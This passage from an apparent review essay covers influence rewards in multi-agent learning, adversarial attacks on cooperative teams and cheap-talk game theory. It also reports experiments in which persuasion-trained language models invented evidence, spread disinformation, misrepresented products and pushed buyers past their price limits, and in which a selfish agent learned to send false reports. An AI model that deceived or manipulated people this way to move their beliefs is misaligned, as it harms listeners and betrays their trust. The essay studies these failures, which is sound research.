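The robot contests have a winner and a loser, so one would expect agents to try to hurt each other. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied teams that share a goal. They took over one member of a trained team and trained it to make the team fail, while its teammates' policies stayed fixed. The attacker's reward combined the damage done with a weighted influence term, much as the reward of Jaques and colleagues combines apples with influence.

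Li and colleagues started from the mutual information between the attacker's action and a teammate's next action, which is the entropy of the teammate's action minus the entropy that remains once the attacker's action is known. They argue that an attacker can shrink the remaining entropy by fitting its own moves to what its teammates were already going to do, so that its actions predict theirs well without changing them much. They therefore dropped the remaining entropy from the formula and replaced the teammate's overall entropy with a measure of how close each teammate comes to a harmful target action chosen by a second learning agent.

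Their attack beat four rival attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the 12 were battles in the video game StarCraft II, and the other six were exercises in controlling a robot's joints. In one battle, the attacker split its side into groups that reached the enemy at different times, and the survivors spread their fire over many targets. Li and colleagues also tested the attacks on ten small wheeled robots whose task was to gather in one place. Under the rival attacks, the attacking robot moved off alone while the others gathered as usual. The new attack also drew one other robot away from the group to join the attacker.

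Li and colleagues also tested an attacker with ordinary mutual information as its influence term, at four different weights but on only two tasks. The attacker often did worse than one with no influence term, and its results got worse as the weight rose. The researchers attribute this to mutual information running in both directions. That explanation probably depends on errors in the attacker's predictions, because under an exact counterfactual calculation a teammate that ignores the attacker yields no mutual information. A simpler explanation is that an attacker rewarded for any change in its teammates puts effort into changes that do no harm. If so, a reward for any kind of influence is a poor guide for an agent that is trying to do damage, just as it is for one that is trying to help.

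*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) questions whether the attacker's influence caused the failures at all. A team that loses a member to an attacker also loses that member's work, and in the paper's experiments, one teammate acting at random sharply raised the failure rate. This is a fair objection to attributing the whole loss to influence, but it is weaker against the comparison between attacks, since every rival attack also removed a team member. It also doesn't explain why one robot walked off to join the attacker.

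A related problem is that an agent rewarded when a shared task fails can refuse to do its part. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this self-sabotage and presents a training method that prevents it while still letting agents find weaknesses in trained partners.

An attacker can also harm a team by reducing influence. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a team into two groups and uses mutual information to measure the influence of one on the other. The paper's attacker tries to reduce this measure, partly by hiding some of what the first group observes. This hurts teams whose members need to react to one another. A team can therefore score high because an attacker is misleading it, or low because its members can no longer respond to one another.

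### When a meaningless signal helps

A random signal can be valuable when agents mainly need to match each other's choices, although it was useless at best in the cases so far. For example, a traffic light's colour is useful to drivers only because everyone responds to it in the same way.

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a correlated equilibrium, the players first receive signals from a shared random device, and each does best by following their signal as long as the others follow theirs.

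A game in *Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim) shows the gain. Two players each choose X or Y without seeing the other's choice. If both choose X, the first player gets 9 points and the second gets 3. If both choose Y, the first gets 3 and the second gets 9. If they choose differently, neither gets any points.

In one equilibrium without a signal, each player randomises, choosing their preferred option three quarters of the time. The probability that both choose X is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, and the probability that both choose Y is the same. Each player's average payoff is therefore 3/16 × 9 + 3/16 × 3 = 2.25. If both players instead see the same fair coin flip and choose X on heads and Y on tails, they always match, and each averages (9 + 3) / 2 = 6. Neither has a reason to deviate, because a player who does so while the other follows the coin gets nothing.

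Suppose a speaker tosses the coin and announces the result, and each player independently follows the announcement 90% of the time, like the listener in the two-door game. The players match 82% of the time and average 4.92 points each, still more than twice the 2.25. The speaker earns 0.531 bits from each player, the same as before.

| Speaker | Influence reward per listener | Listener's result | Result without the speaker |
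|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, two doors | 0.531 bits | wins 90% | wins 50% |
| Names the wrong door | 0.531 bits | wins 10% | wins 50% |
| Tosses a coin, two doors | 0.531 bits | wins 50% | wins 50% |
| Tosses a coin, matching game | 0.531 bits | 4.92 points | 2.25 points |

The coin contains no information about the payoffs in either game. It helps in the matching game because each player can use it to predict what the other will do. It doesn't help a single listener choosing a door, because the listener has nobody to match.

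People can learn to use such signals. Duffy and colleagues had volunteers play the matching game with a device that announced X or Y, and with a device that showed one of two meaningless symbols. Players found the announcements easier to use, but they also learned to use the symbols, and different groups settled on different meanings for them. Players who kept the same partner often ignored both devices and simply took turns, which also gives each player 6 points on average.

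Forges and Ray (2024) recall Aumann's observation that in a two-player zero-sum game, no shared signal can leave both players better off than in equilibrium. The robot contests were two-player zero-sum games, so a random signal could not have benefited both players.

### Signals that people rightly follow to their cost

A shared signal can also leave everyone worse off even when each player does best to obey it. Duffy and Feltovich tested this in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010), using the game of Chicken. Each player cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 7 points, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the cooperator gets 3. A mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player.

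In one treatment, the mediator told both players to defect 20% of the time, and told one to defect and the other to cooperate the remaining 80%. If both obey, each averages 4.8 points, less than the 5.4 they would get from the equilibrium in which each randomises independently. But obeying is still each player's better choice if the other obeys. A player told to defect expects 6 points from obeying and 5.67 from cooperating instead. A player told to cooperate knows that the other will defect, so obeying earns 3 points and disobeying earns 0.

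The table also lists the influence reward that the mediator would earn from each player if both always obeyed. That reward equals the entropy of the recommendations the player hears.

| Recommendations | Influence reward per player | Points per player | Best to obey if the other does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss decides who defects | 1.00 bits | 6.00 | Yes |
| "Bad" | 0.97 bits | 4.80 | Yes |
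| "Good" | 0.92 bits | 6.33 | Yes |
| "Very good" | 0.47 bits | 6.80 | No |
| None | 0 | 5.40 | – |

The mediator would earn more influence reward from the bad recommendations than from the good ones, and least from the very good ones, which would benefit the players most. The very good recommendations usually tell both players to cooperate, so they vary little, and the formula rewards variety.

Human players were more selective, typically following recommendations only when the recommendations were a correlated equilibrium and gave higher payoffs than the game's Nash equilibria. They followed the bad and very good recommendations less often, though in nearly all cases still more often than chance. Forges and Ray report that in recent experiments most people follow a mediator's advice, and that it is hard to tell why.

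A remedy for gaming that banned every arbitrary signal would remove the coin from the matching game as well as the two-door game. The players in the matching game would fall from 6 points each to 2.25 if they went back to randomising independently. A subtler remedy that compared the speaker's announcement with the one it might have made could make the same mistake. The two players get 12 points between them whether the speaker announces heads or tails, so the coin would appear worthless. Its benefit appears only in a comparison with no signal at all, where the players would get 4.5 points between them.

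## Whether listeners stop following useless signals

In the two-door game, the coin-tossing speaker and the liar earn influence reward only while the listener keeps opening the door they name. A listener that learns from its results has good reason to stop. This is Jaques and colleagues' main defence of the influence reward, and it applies to the version in which agents send messages.

### The free-listener argument

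A listener can ignore messages, and task reward alone trains its choice of actions, so it should learn to respond only when doing so earns it more reward. Jaques and colleagues therefore hypothesise that a message must contain useful information to influence a listener.

The argument works in the lopsided game, where the prize is behind the left door 90% of the time. A listener wins more by always opening the left door than by following a coin toss, so task reward trains it to ignore the coin. It then responds the same way to "left" and "right", so the coin-tossing speaker earns no influence reward. The listener wins every round by following a truthful speaker, so it keeps following, and that speaker keeps earning 0.469 bits.

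But a listener that gains nothing from a signal may also lose nothing by following it. Suppose the speaker says "right" whenever the prize is on the right, and also in one out of nine rounds when the prize is on the left. It then says "right" in 20% of rounds, and half of those announcements are false. A listener that hears "right" wins half the time whichever door it opens. If it always follows the signal, it wins 90% of rounds overall, the same as it would with no speaker. The speaker earns 0.722 bits, about 50% more than it would for telling the truth.

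| Speaker | Listener | Influence reward | Listener's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | follows | 0.469 bits | 100% |
| Truthful, except for some false "right"s | follows | 0.722 bits | 90% |
| Tosses a coin | follows | 1 bit | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | always opens left | 0 | 90% |

So the freedom to ignore messages protects a fully trained listener from harm, but it doesn't guarantee any benefit.

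### What the message experiments found

In the message experiments, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners acted on a message only when it was worth acting on. They also measured the mutual information between a speaker's symbol and the listener's next action, which they call instantaneous coordination. It was high for agents with the influence reward, but only in steps where influence was at least average, and almost zero for agents without the reward.

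An obedient listener could produce the same pattern. In the lopsided game, a listener that follows a truthful speaker in every round still receives above-average influence in only 10% of rounds, because the rare announcement has 3.32 bits of influence and the common one has 0.152. The coordination result is also partly due to the choice of measures. Influence and coordination both measure how closely the listener's next action depends on the symbol, so steps chosen for high influence will tend to show high coordination.

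The other main evidence is a positive correlation between how much agents responded to messages and how much task reward they collected. Jaques and colleagues sampled 100 experimental conditions, which differed in their random seeds and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, so responsiveness to messages accounts for about 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12% in Harvest.

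Influence and reward would be correlated across settings if the messages helped the listeners, but also if some settings trained better agents. A good learning rate produces agents that collect more apples and make more use of everything they observe, including messages. Suppose agents trained under poor settings earn 100 points and would have earned 110 without messages, while agents trained under good settings earn 200 and would have earned 220. If the better agents also respond more to messages, influence and reward are perfectly correlated even though the messages lowered every listener's score.

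A better test would change the messages that one trained listener receives and check whether that listener then collects fewer apples. But Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn that blanking out the messages can make a neural network fail merely because its input differs from what it was trained on. Replacing each message with one the same speaker sent at a different time would reduce this problem.

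The comparison between training methods is stronger evidence than the correlation. For most of training, groups whose message-choosing part learned from the influence reward scored higher than groups where it learned only from task reward. That would be surprising if the listeners had been following noise. But these are group scores, so some listeners could have done worse while others gained.

### Signalling without listening

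Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling from positive listening, which people tend to conflate as communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than an empty message would.

They tested whether one can occur without the other. Two agents played one-round games in which each picked an action, and each agent had a table giving its payoff for every pair of actions. Both agents could see both tables. Before acting, one agent sent a symbol and the other replied. The program drew new payoffs at random every round, so the agents' interests sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted.

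The agents appeared to be communicating. Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency, which they defined as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In games with two actions per player, it was 0.202. They then trained agents whose messages the program replaced with random symbols before any agent saw them, and speaker consistency was 0.198. With four actions, it was 0.510 with real messages and 0.487 with scrambled ones. With eight, it was 0.541 with real messages and 0.597 with scrambled ones.

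The speaker consistency in the scrambled runs came from the design of the network, not from communication, since no agent ever received the original messages. The same internal layers fed both the choice of action and the choice of symbol, so the symbols tended to track the actions, even when the symbol-choosing part received no training (0.171 in the smallest games). When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and symbols, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

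Lowe and colleagues tested whether agents were listening with a measure called the causal influence of communication. It is the mutual information between a message and the other agent's next action, with the rest of the situation held fixed. This is essentially the influence reward for messages that Jaques and colleagues developed at the same time, but Lowe and colleagues used it only for diagnosis.

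The score was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of the smallest games, 97.9% of the middle-sized ones and 99.9% of the largest. A message with no effect gives the minimum score, which in this calculation is the natural logarithm of the number of messages, not zero. The listeners were ignoring the messages. They had little reason to use them, because a separate network trained to predict an agent's action from the payoffs did about as well without the message as with it.

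This supports the free-listener argument, because learners trained on task reward did ignore messages that contained no new information. It also weakens some of the evidence from Jaques and colleagues, who cite higher speaker consistency as a sign that their influence-trained agents sent more meaningful messages. Their agents also chose actions and symbols from shared layers. The agents they compared against had the same design, so shared layers alone cannot explain the difference in consistency, but listeners may still ignore a consistent speaker.

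Lowe and colleagues also show that instantaneous coordination can be low even when one agent is listening to another. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other always picks the best reply. If the payoffs change every round, the best reply to the same announcement changes too, so the announcements and replies look unrelated when averaged over many rounds. Low coordination among the comparison agents in Cleanup and Harvest therefore doesn't prove that they ignored each other.

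Neither property shows that the listener benefits. Both hold in the two-door game, where the liar's announcements depend perfectly on where the prize is and the listener's choice depends on the announcements, yet the listener wins less often than it would by guessing. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and defines a stricter version, in which several other messages would each have led the listener to act differently. The stricter version still depends only on whether the listener's behaviour changes, not on whether the change helps.

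### Cheap talk and silence

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and cannot be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender knows a number that the receiver doesn't, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects how well both of them do. In equilibrium, the sender effectively reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in. The closer the two players' preferences are, the more the messages can reveal. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in one of the proofs, and the theorem still holds.

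For example, suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver wants its action to match the number, and the sender wants the action to be 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and what it wants. The receiver cannot trust exact reports, because the sender would gain by exaggerating slightly. But the sender can credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver responds with the middle of the interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the number is exactly 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers the lower response for any number below 0.3 and the higher response for any number above it, so it has no reason to lie. Dividing the range into more than two intervals would give it a reason to lie. If the sender wanted the action to be 0.25 higher or more, the receiver could not believe anything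 it said.

Cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are random and the receiver ignores them. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

In the lopsided two-door game, babbling is the only equilibrium if the speaker earns only influence reward. The listener follows "right" only if it is true at least half the time, so the speaker can say it in at most 20% of rounds. Up to that rate, "right" earns at least 2.32 bits and "left" earns at most 0.32, so training pushes the speaker to say "right" more often. Above 20%, the listener stops following. The speaker then earns nothing whatever it says, so the influence reward gives it no reason to become truthful again. In the original game, where the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, a truthful speaker says each word half the time, so the influence reward gives it no reason to stop being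 truthful.

A speaker has a hard time winning back a listener's trust. Suppose the speaker in the lopsided game starts out nearly random and gradually becomes more accurate, with the same accuracy for both doors. The listener gains nothing from following "right" until the speaker is correct more than 90% of the time, so the listener doesn't respond to improvements below that level.

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes this trap and tests whether an influence reward for the speaker helps agents escape it. A speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols. A listener saw the symbol and a second digit, and had to give the sum of the two digits. Both earned one point for a correct answer, so their interests were identical. Agents can earn an average reward of 0.1 without communicating, and Eccles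 and colleagues counted a run as good if the average at the end was above 0.2. None of the 50 runs with the influence reward was good, and none of the 50 runs with no extra reward was either.

They explain that, for a fixed listener, the speaker's best way to gain influence does not depend on the digit it sees, so the reward gives it no reason to send different symbols for different digits. The reward also brought no significant gain in their second game, in which one agent finds treasure that only the other can reach.

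In Cleanup, the best message agents that Jaques and colleagues trained still had some influence, even though they chose their symbols with no task reward. Results from Lowe and colleagues suggest a possible reason. If shared layers made the symbols track the speaker's plans automatically, listeners could learn from them even though the speaker wasn't rewarded for being informative. Retraining the agents with separate networks would test this guess.

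Selfish agents often fail to communicate when they have to invent a language. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), selfish agents learned to divide a pool of items fairly when they could exchange messages with built-in meanings, but they did not negotiate through arbitrary symbols. Agents that were also rewarded for the other agent's success did use the symbols.

More recent models benefit much more from cheap talk. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of negotiating models with conflicting goals reached 18.0% joint efficiency without talking and 63.2% when they could talk over several turns. Even with fully compatible goals, talking raised efficiency from 56.8% to 87.2%. The most likely explanation is that these models already share a language. But a listener that already understands a message, much like a person listening to a chatbot, may also believe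 it from the start and then have to learn to stop.

### Paying the listener to listen

One way to get agents to communicate is to reward the listener for responding. Eccles and colleagues gave listeners a training incentive to act differently from how they would have acted without the messages. With this incentive alone, 88% of runs in the digit game were good. An incentive for speakers to make their symbols depend on what they observed gave 98% on its own, and the two together gave 100%. In the treasure game, 28% of runs were good with no incentive, 64% with the listener's, 84% with the speaker's and 94% with both.

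Eccles and colleagues caution that most ways of acting on messages don't help with the task. They intended the incentives only to get agents using the channel, so that task reward could then shape a useful code. Their games were fully cooperative, and they warn that where agents' interests differ, the same incentives could make an agent easier to exploit.

Jaques and colleagues tried something similar in their basic version, where agents influence each other through physical actions. They gave the influence reward to both the influencer and the listener, which sometimes helped. The best setting in Cleanup included this "influencee reward", but the best setting in Harvest did not. The best Cleanup setting also had a single influencer, as did the run in which one agent's movements showed the others whether apples had grown. If that run used the same setting, the influencee reward gave the others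 a reason to respond to the influencer besides finding apples.

Suppose the listener in the lopsided game earns one point for the prize and w points for each bit of influence it receives. It averages 0.5 + w if it follows signals chosen by coin toss and 0.9 if it always opens the left door, so following the coin earns more when w is above 0.4. Following a truthful speaker would average 1 + 0.469w, which is more than the coin gives as long as w is below about 0.94. When w is between 0.4 and 0.94, the listener would therefore do better with a truthful speaker but still follows the coin, and the speaker earns more influence reward by tossing the coin than by telling the truth.

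If both agents earn only influence reward, a meaningless code can be the best outcome for both. Suppose the speaker tosses a coin to choose which door to name, and the listener always opens that door. Each earns one bit, the most possible with two announcements and two doors, so neither can gain by changing alone. They would earn just as much if the listener always opened the other door. With eight symbols and eight actions, there are 40,320 ways to pair each symbol with a different action. All of them earn the maximum if the speaker uses every symbol equally often, even if the symbols don't refer to anything in the world.

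Fernando and colleagues simulated two agents moving around a ring. Each agent earned a reward for influencing the other and a matching "impressionability" reward for being influenced. With no task to do, the agents settled into repeated patterns of crossing each other. The researchers wanted this behaviour because they were modelling how infants and carers seem to interact for the sake of interacting.

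They then gave one of the agents a task. At the start of each episode, it learned which half of the ring was the target. It earned a point for every step its partner spent there and lost one for every step its partner spent in the other half. The partner earned nothing for being in either half. Without influence and impressionability rewards, the partner did not cooperate. With both, the first agent learned to steer its partner to the target half. Steering worked less well with the influence reward alone.

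The partner lost nothing by going along, because it had no task of its own. A partner with its own task could be steered in the same way, as long as the reward for being influenced outweighed what it lost on that task.

### Listeners that cannot stop, or stop too late

A listener can ignore a message and be no worse off than if nobody had sent it, but a physical obstacle can leave it worse off whatever it does. Suppose the listener can see which of two doors hides the prize and would win every round, but an influencer tosses a coin each round and locks one of the doors. Pulling a locked door carries a small penalty, so the listener learns always to open the unlocked one. The influencer earns a full bit of influence reward, and the listener's win rate falls from 100% to 50%. More training won't help, because the listener is already right to respond to the lock. The free-listener argument doesn't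 account for this loss, because it compares responding to a signal with ignoring it, not with a round in which nobody locked a door.

Useless messages can also be hard to ignore. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) proved that such messages cannot affect a learner that keeps a separate entry for every situation. But they found that the messages can hinder, help or steer learners built on neural networks.

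A listener that could learn to ignore a signal may also take a long time to do so. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained six agents to explore a grid together, with a reward for each newly visited cell. The agents learned to share what they had seen. The researchers then replaced one of them with a selfish agent and trained it while the other five stayed fixed. Although it was rewarded only for the cells it visited itself, it learned to send false reports about which areas it had covered. Finally, they held the selfish agent fixed and let the others resume training.

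| Stage | Team's average return | Selfish agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team, before the replacement | 67.1 | – |
| Selfish agent cannot send messages | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Selfish agent sends messages, team fixed | 45.6 | 103.7 |
| Selfish agent sends messages, team retrained | 60.8 | 32.9 |

The retrained listeners recovered most of their losses, and the selfish agent ended up worse off than when it could not send messages. This is good evidence that learners stop following harmful signals. But retraining took a while, and in a follow-up with four agents, *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023), the team retrained for 6 million steps, as long as the selfish agent had trained. The selfish agent also stayed fixed while the team retrained, and it might have found new lies if it had kept learning. An AI listener whose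 policy is fixed after training would not recover at all.

Jaques and colleagues argue that lying doesn't benefit a speaker in repeated play, because an unreliable speaker loses influence over time. Whether this holds depends on how soon the speaker loses influence. At their discount factor, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its value. If the listener needs millions of training steps to lose trust, the loss barely affects the speaker's return, and the speaker stops lying only after lying has stopped working. The prospect of losing influence can deter a speaker only if the listener notices the lies within an episode, which is possible here because the agents have memory.

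Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that repeated play may be necessary and that agents that meet only once might lie. Strangers also may not share a code. Cope and Schoots point out that agents trained together usually store their code in their networks, where a newcomer has no access to it. They trained pairs to agree on a new code at each meeting. A teacher first assigned symbols to things that both agents could see, then used a symbol to tell the student about something only the teacher could see. During training, the program randomly changed or reshuffled the symbols so that no fixed code would work, and the agents then communicated better with strangers. This helps a student understand an unfamiliar teacher but not judge its honesty, because the teacher could label everything correctly in the first phase and then lie about what the student cannot see.

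## Language models rewarded for changing people's choices

Most of the listeners so far were programs that had to learn what a signal meant, but a person talking to a chatbot already understands its messages. Developers who train a language model to influence people usually reward movement towards a chosen target, such as a sale, a vote or agreement with a claim. They rarely reward just any change in behaviour.

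In the two-door game, suppose the speaker gets a targeted reward, equal to the rise in the listener's probability of opening the left door compared with 50% when nobody speaks. The listener follows announcements 90% of the time, as before. A speaker that tosses a coin raises the probability by 0.4 in half the rounds and lowers it by 0.4 in the rest, so its average reward is zero. A truthful speaker also averages zero, because the truth favours the left door only half the time. A speaker that always says "left" earns 0.4 every round, although the listener wins only half the time, the same as guessing. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues reverses this ranking, giving the first two speakers 0.531 bits each and the third zero.

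A listener that understood the speaker's strategy would not fall for this. Let q be its belief that the prize is on the left, m the probability that the speaker says "left", and q₁ and q₂ its beliefs after hearing "left" and "right". The rules of probability require

m q₁ + (1 − m) q₂ = q,

so its average belief cannot move. If the speaker always says "left", m is 1 and the announcement changes nothing. A speaker can earn a reward for shifting beliefs only if the listener started with a mistaken belief, which the truth might correct, or misjudges the speaker.

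A speaker can earn a reward for changing a listener's choices even when the listener makes no mistakes. In the lopsided game, the speaker that sometimes said "right" truthfully and sometimes falsely got its listener to open the right-hand door in 20% of rounds. Without a speaker, the listener would never open that door, but it would win just as often.

### Accuracy under training for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

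To make the models more persuasive, the researchers built a reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This is a mild form of optimisation, because the chatbot itself does not change and could have given any of those replies without the reward model.

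With two open-weight Llama models, this selection for the predicted effect on the listener increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The researchers rated accuracy using a version of GPT-4o with web search, whose scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not significantly change persuasion.

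The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. In those conversations the chatbots made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, and 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, and 16.0% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, while the average condition produced about one.

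A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect on their opinions remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), newer systems persuaded people more effectively than elite debaters, including four world champions.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, applied much stronger pressure by training the speaker on the listener's change of belief. A small language model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror in cases taken from records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could identify invented evidence. After three rounds of argument, the prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability of convicting minus the initial probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

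With a stubborn juror who started at 0.1, the largest possible shift was 0.9. Training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. By the end of training, the smaller model, playing the prosecutor, invented evidence in nearly every trial against the stubborn juror and in 73% of trials against a juror who started at 0.5. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house viewing and when giving nutrition advice, neither of which was part of their training.

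Competition for an audience had weaker and less consistent effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model on the version most of them chose. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict their comments. GPT-4o then flagged harmful content, and its labels matched human ones for 88 of 100 sampled messages.

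The table shows the percentage of messages flagged before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns show the average relative change across both models and both methods, first for the original audience and then for an audience that El and Zou defined by demographic traits instead of biographies.

| Flagged content | Qwen | Llama | Change, first audience | Change, second audience |
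|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 | +22.1% | −5.7% |

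The large percentages partly reflect low starting rates. The best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's rate fell. With the second audience, the models' win rates improved at least as much, but most of the rise in disinformation disappeared. Misrepresentation and populism rose with both audiences.

The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training runs. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales, from Llama trained on the majority's choice, beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama trained with text feedback. The election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The general pattern still holds, but these pairs don't show how much harm accompanied each gain.

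### Whether the false claims do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues found more evidence that false claims accompany something else that persuades people than that the false claims themselves persuade. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion best, and each additional claim was associated with a shift of about 0.30 points. When they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. A model pushed to supply more facts probably makes more false claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

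El and Zou's sales results also suggest that lies explain little of the gain from training. Llama trained with text feedback won 55.9% of comparisons against its untrained version. In 1,024 comparisons, one for each product in the test set, that would be about 61 more wins than an even split. The number of pitches flagged as misleading rose only from about 23 to 27. Even if every additional misleading pitch won because it was misleading, those pitches would explain only a small part of the gain. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

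In the trial experiments, lies seem to have mattered more. Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies across 8,800 arguments, adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its mind were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief in guilt. Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with a higher belief. These are correlations, and the juror was a language model, which may be easier to fool than a person. But the reward did not distinguish between the two kinds of strategy, so training could favour whichever the prosecutor found first.

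The trained prosecutors did not always identify the evidence they invented as false. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was true. Later versions of a model judged more of the same false claims to be true than earlier versions did, and models made more mistakes when asked during a trial than when asked separately. So a reward for changing someone else's beliefs can also make the speaker worse at judging what is true.

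An additional training objective taught the models to identify false claims almost perfectly, but they used about as many forbidden strategies as before. Defining those strategies in the prompt reduced their use at first, but the effect faded as training continued. El and Zou had likewise told their models to be truthful.

A direct penalty worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misconduct in a trial, so three types would cancel the largest possible gain with the stubborn juror. The use of forbidden strategies fell by more than half, but the shift in the juror's belief improved by only about a quarter, far less than without the penalty. Training the model on honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini first gave a better balance between reducing misconduct and persuading the juror.

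This penalty also has a loophole, because it counts each type of misconduct only once per trial. A prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence gets no further penalty for inventing five more. That may be one reason distortion fell less than coercion. The same model also played the juror, identified the misconduct and measured the improvement, so some of the drop could come from prosecutors learning to phrase fabrications in ways this model misses.

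### What the listener loses

A false claim may not leave the listener worse off, and these experiments did not measure whether it did. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and the accuracy of claims, El and Zou measured preferences, and Wei and colleagues rewarded convictions whether or not the defendant was guilty.

In bargaining, researchers can measure the listener's payoff. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiate over groceries by exchanging messages and offers. Each has a limit price, the price it could get on the open market. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in one role at a time against an unchanged opponent. The model's reward was its profit as a share of the gap between the two limit prices. This is a task reward, but the two sides divide a fixed gain, so a seller that already reaches a deal can earn more only by getting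 the buyer to pay more.

Training the seller raised the average price by 0.35 or 0.47 of the gap, depending on the learning algorithm. In the second case, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to walk away. A judge model also rated the trained sellers as less honest, by up to 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But checking the messages alone would not be enough. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both roles, in an example negotiation it sent much the same bland pleasantries as before while its offers went past the other side's limit.

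These experiments show that rewarding a model for moving a listener in a particular direction can lead it to mislead the listener, even when nobody asks for deception. They don't show that the original influence reward would do the same, because that reward has no preferred direction. They also leave the free-listener argument largely untested, because the juror, the simulated audiences and the opposing bargainer never learned from being misled, and most people in the political study had little chance to discover that a particular chatbot was unreliable. El and Zou suggest that real users might draw on outside knowledge to punish fabrications.

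### Influence inside a team of models

Teams of language models are closer to the original setting, because researchers can replay a message and compute how much it changed what followed. Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a message can have influence. Suppose one model writes a plan for solving a maths problem, and a second model reads it and writes the solution. Let J be which of several possible plans the second model receives, Y the text of its solution, A its final answer and R whether that answer is correct. Then

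I(J; R) ≤ I(J; A) ≤ I(J; Y).

The inequalities hold because the program extracts the answer from the text and computes the reward from the answer, and neither step can add information about which plan came first.

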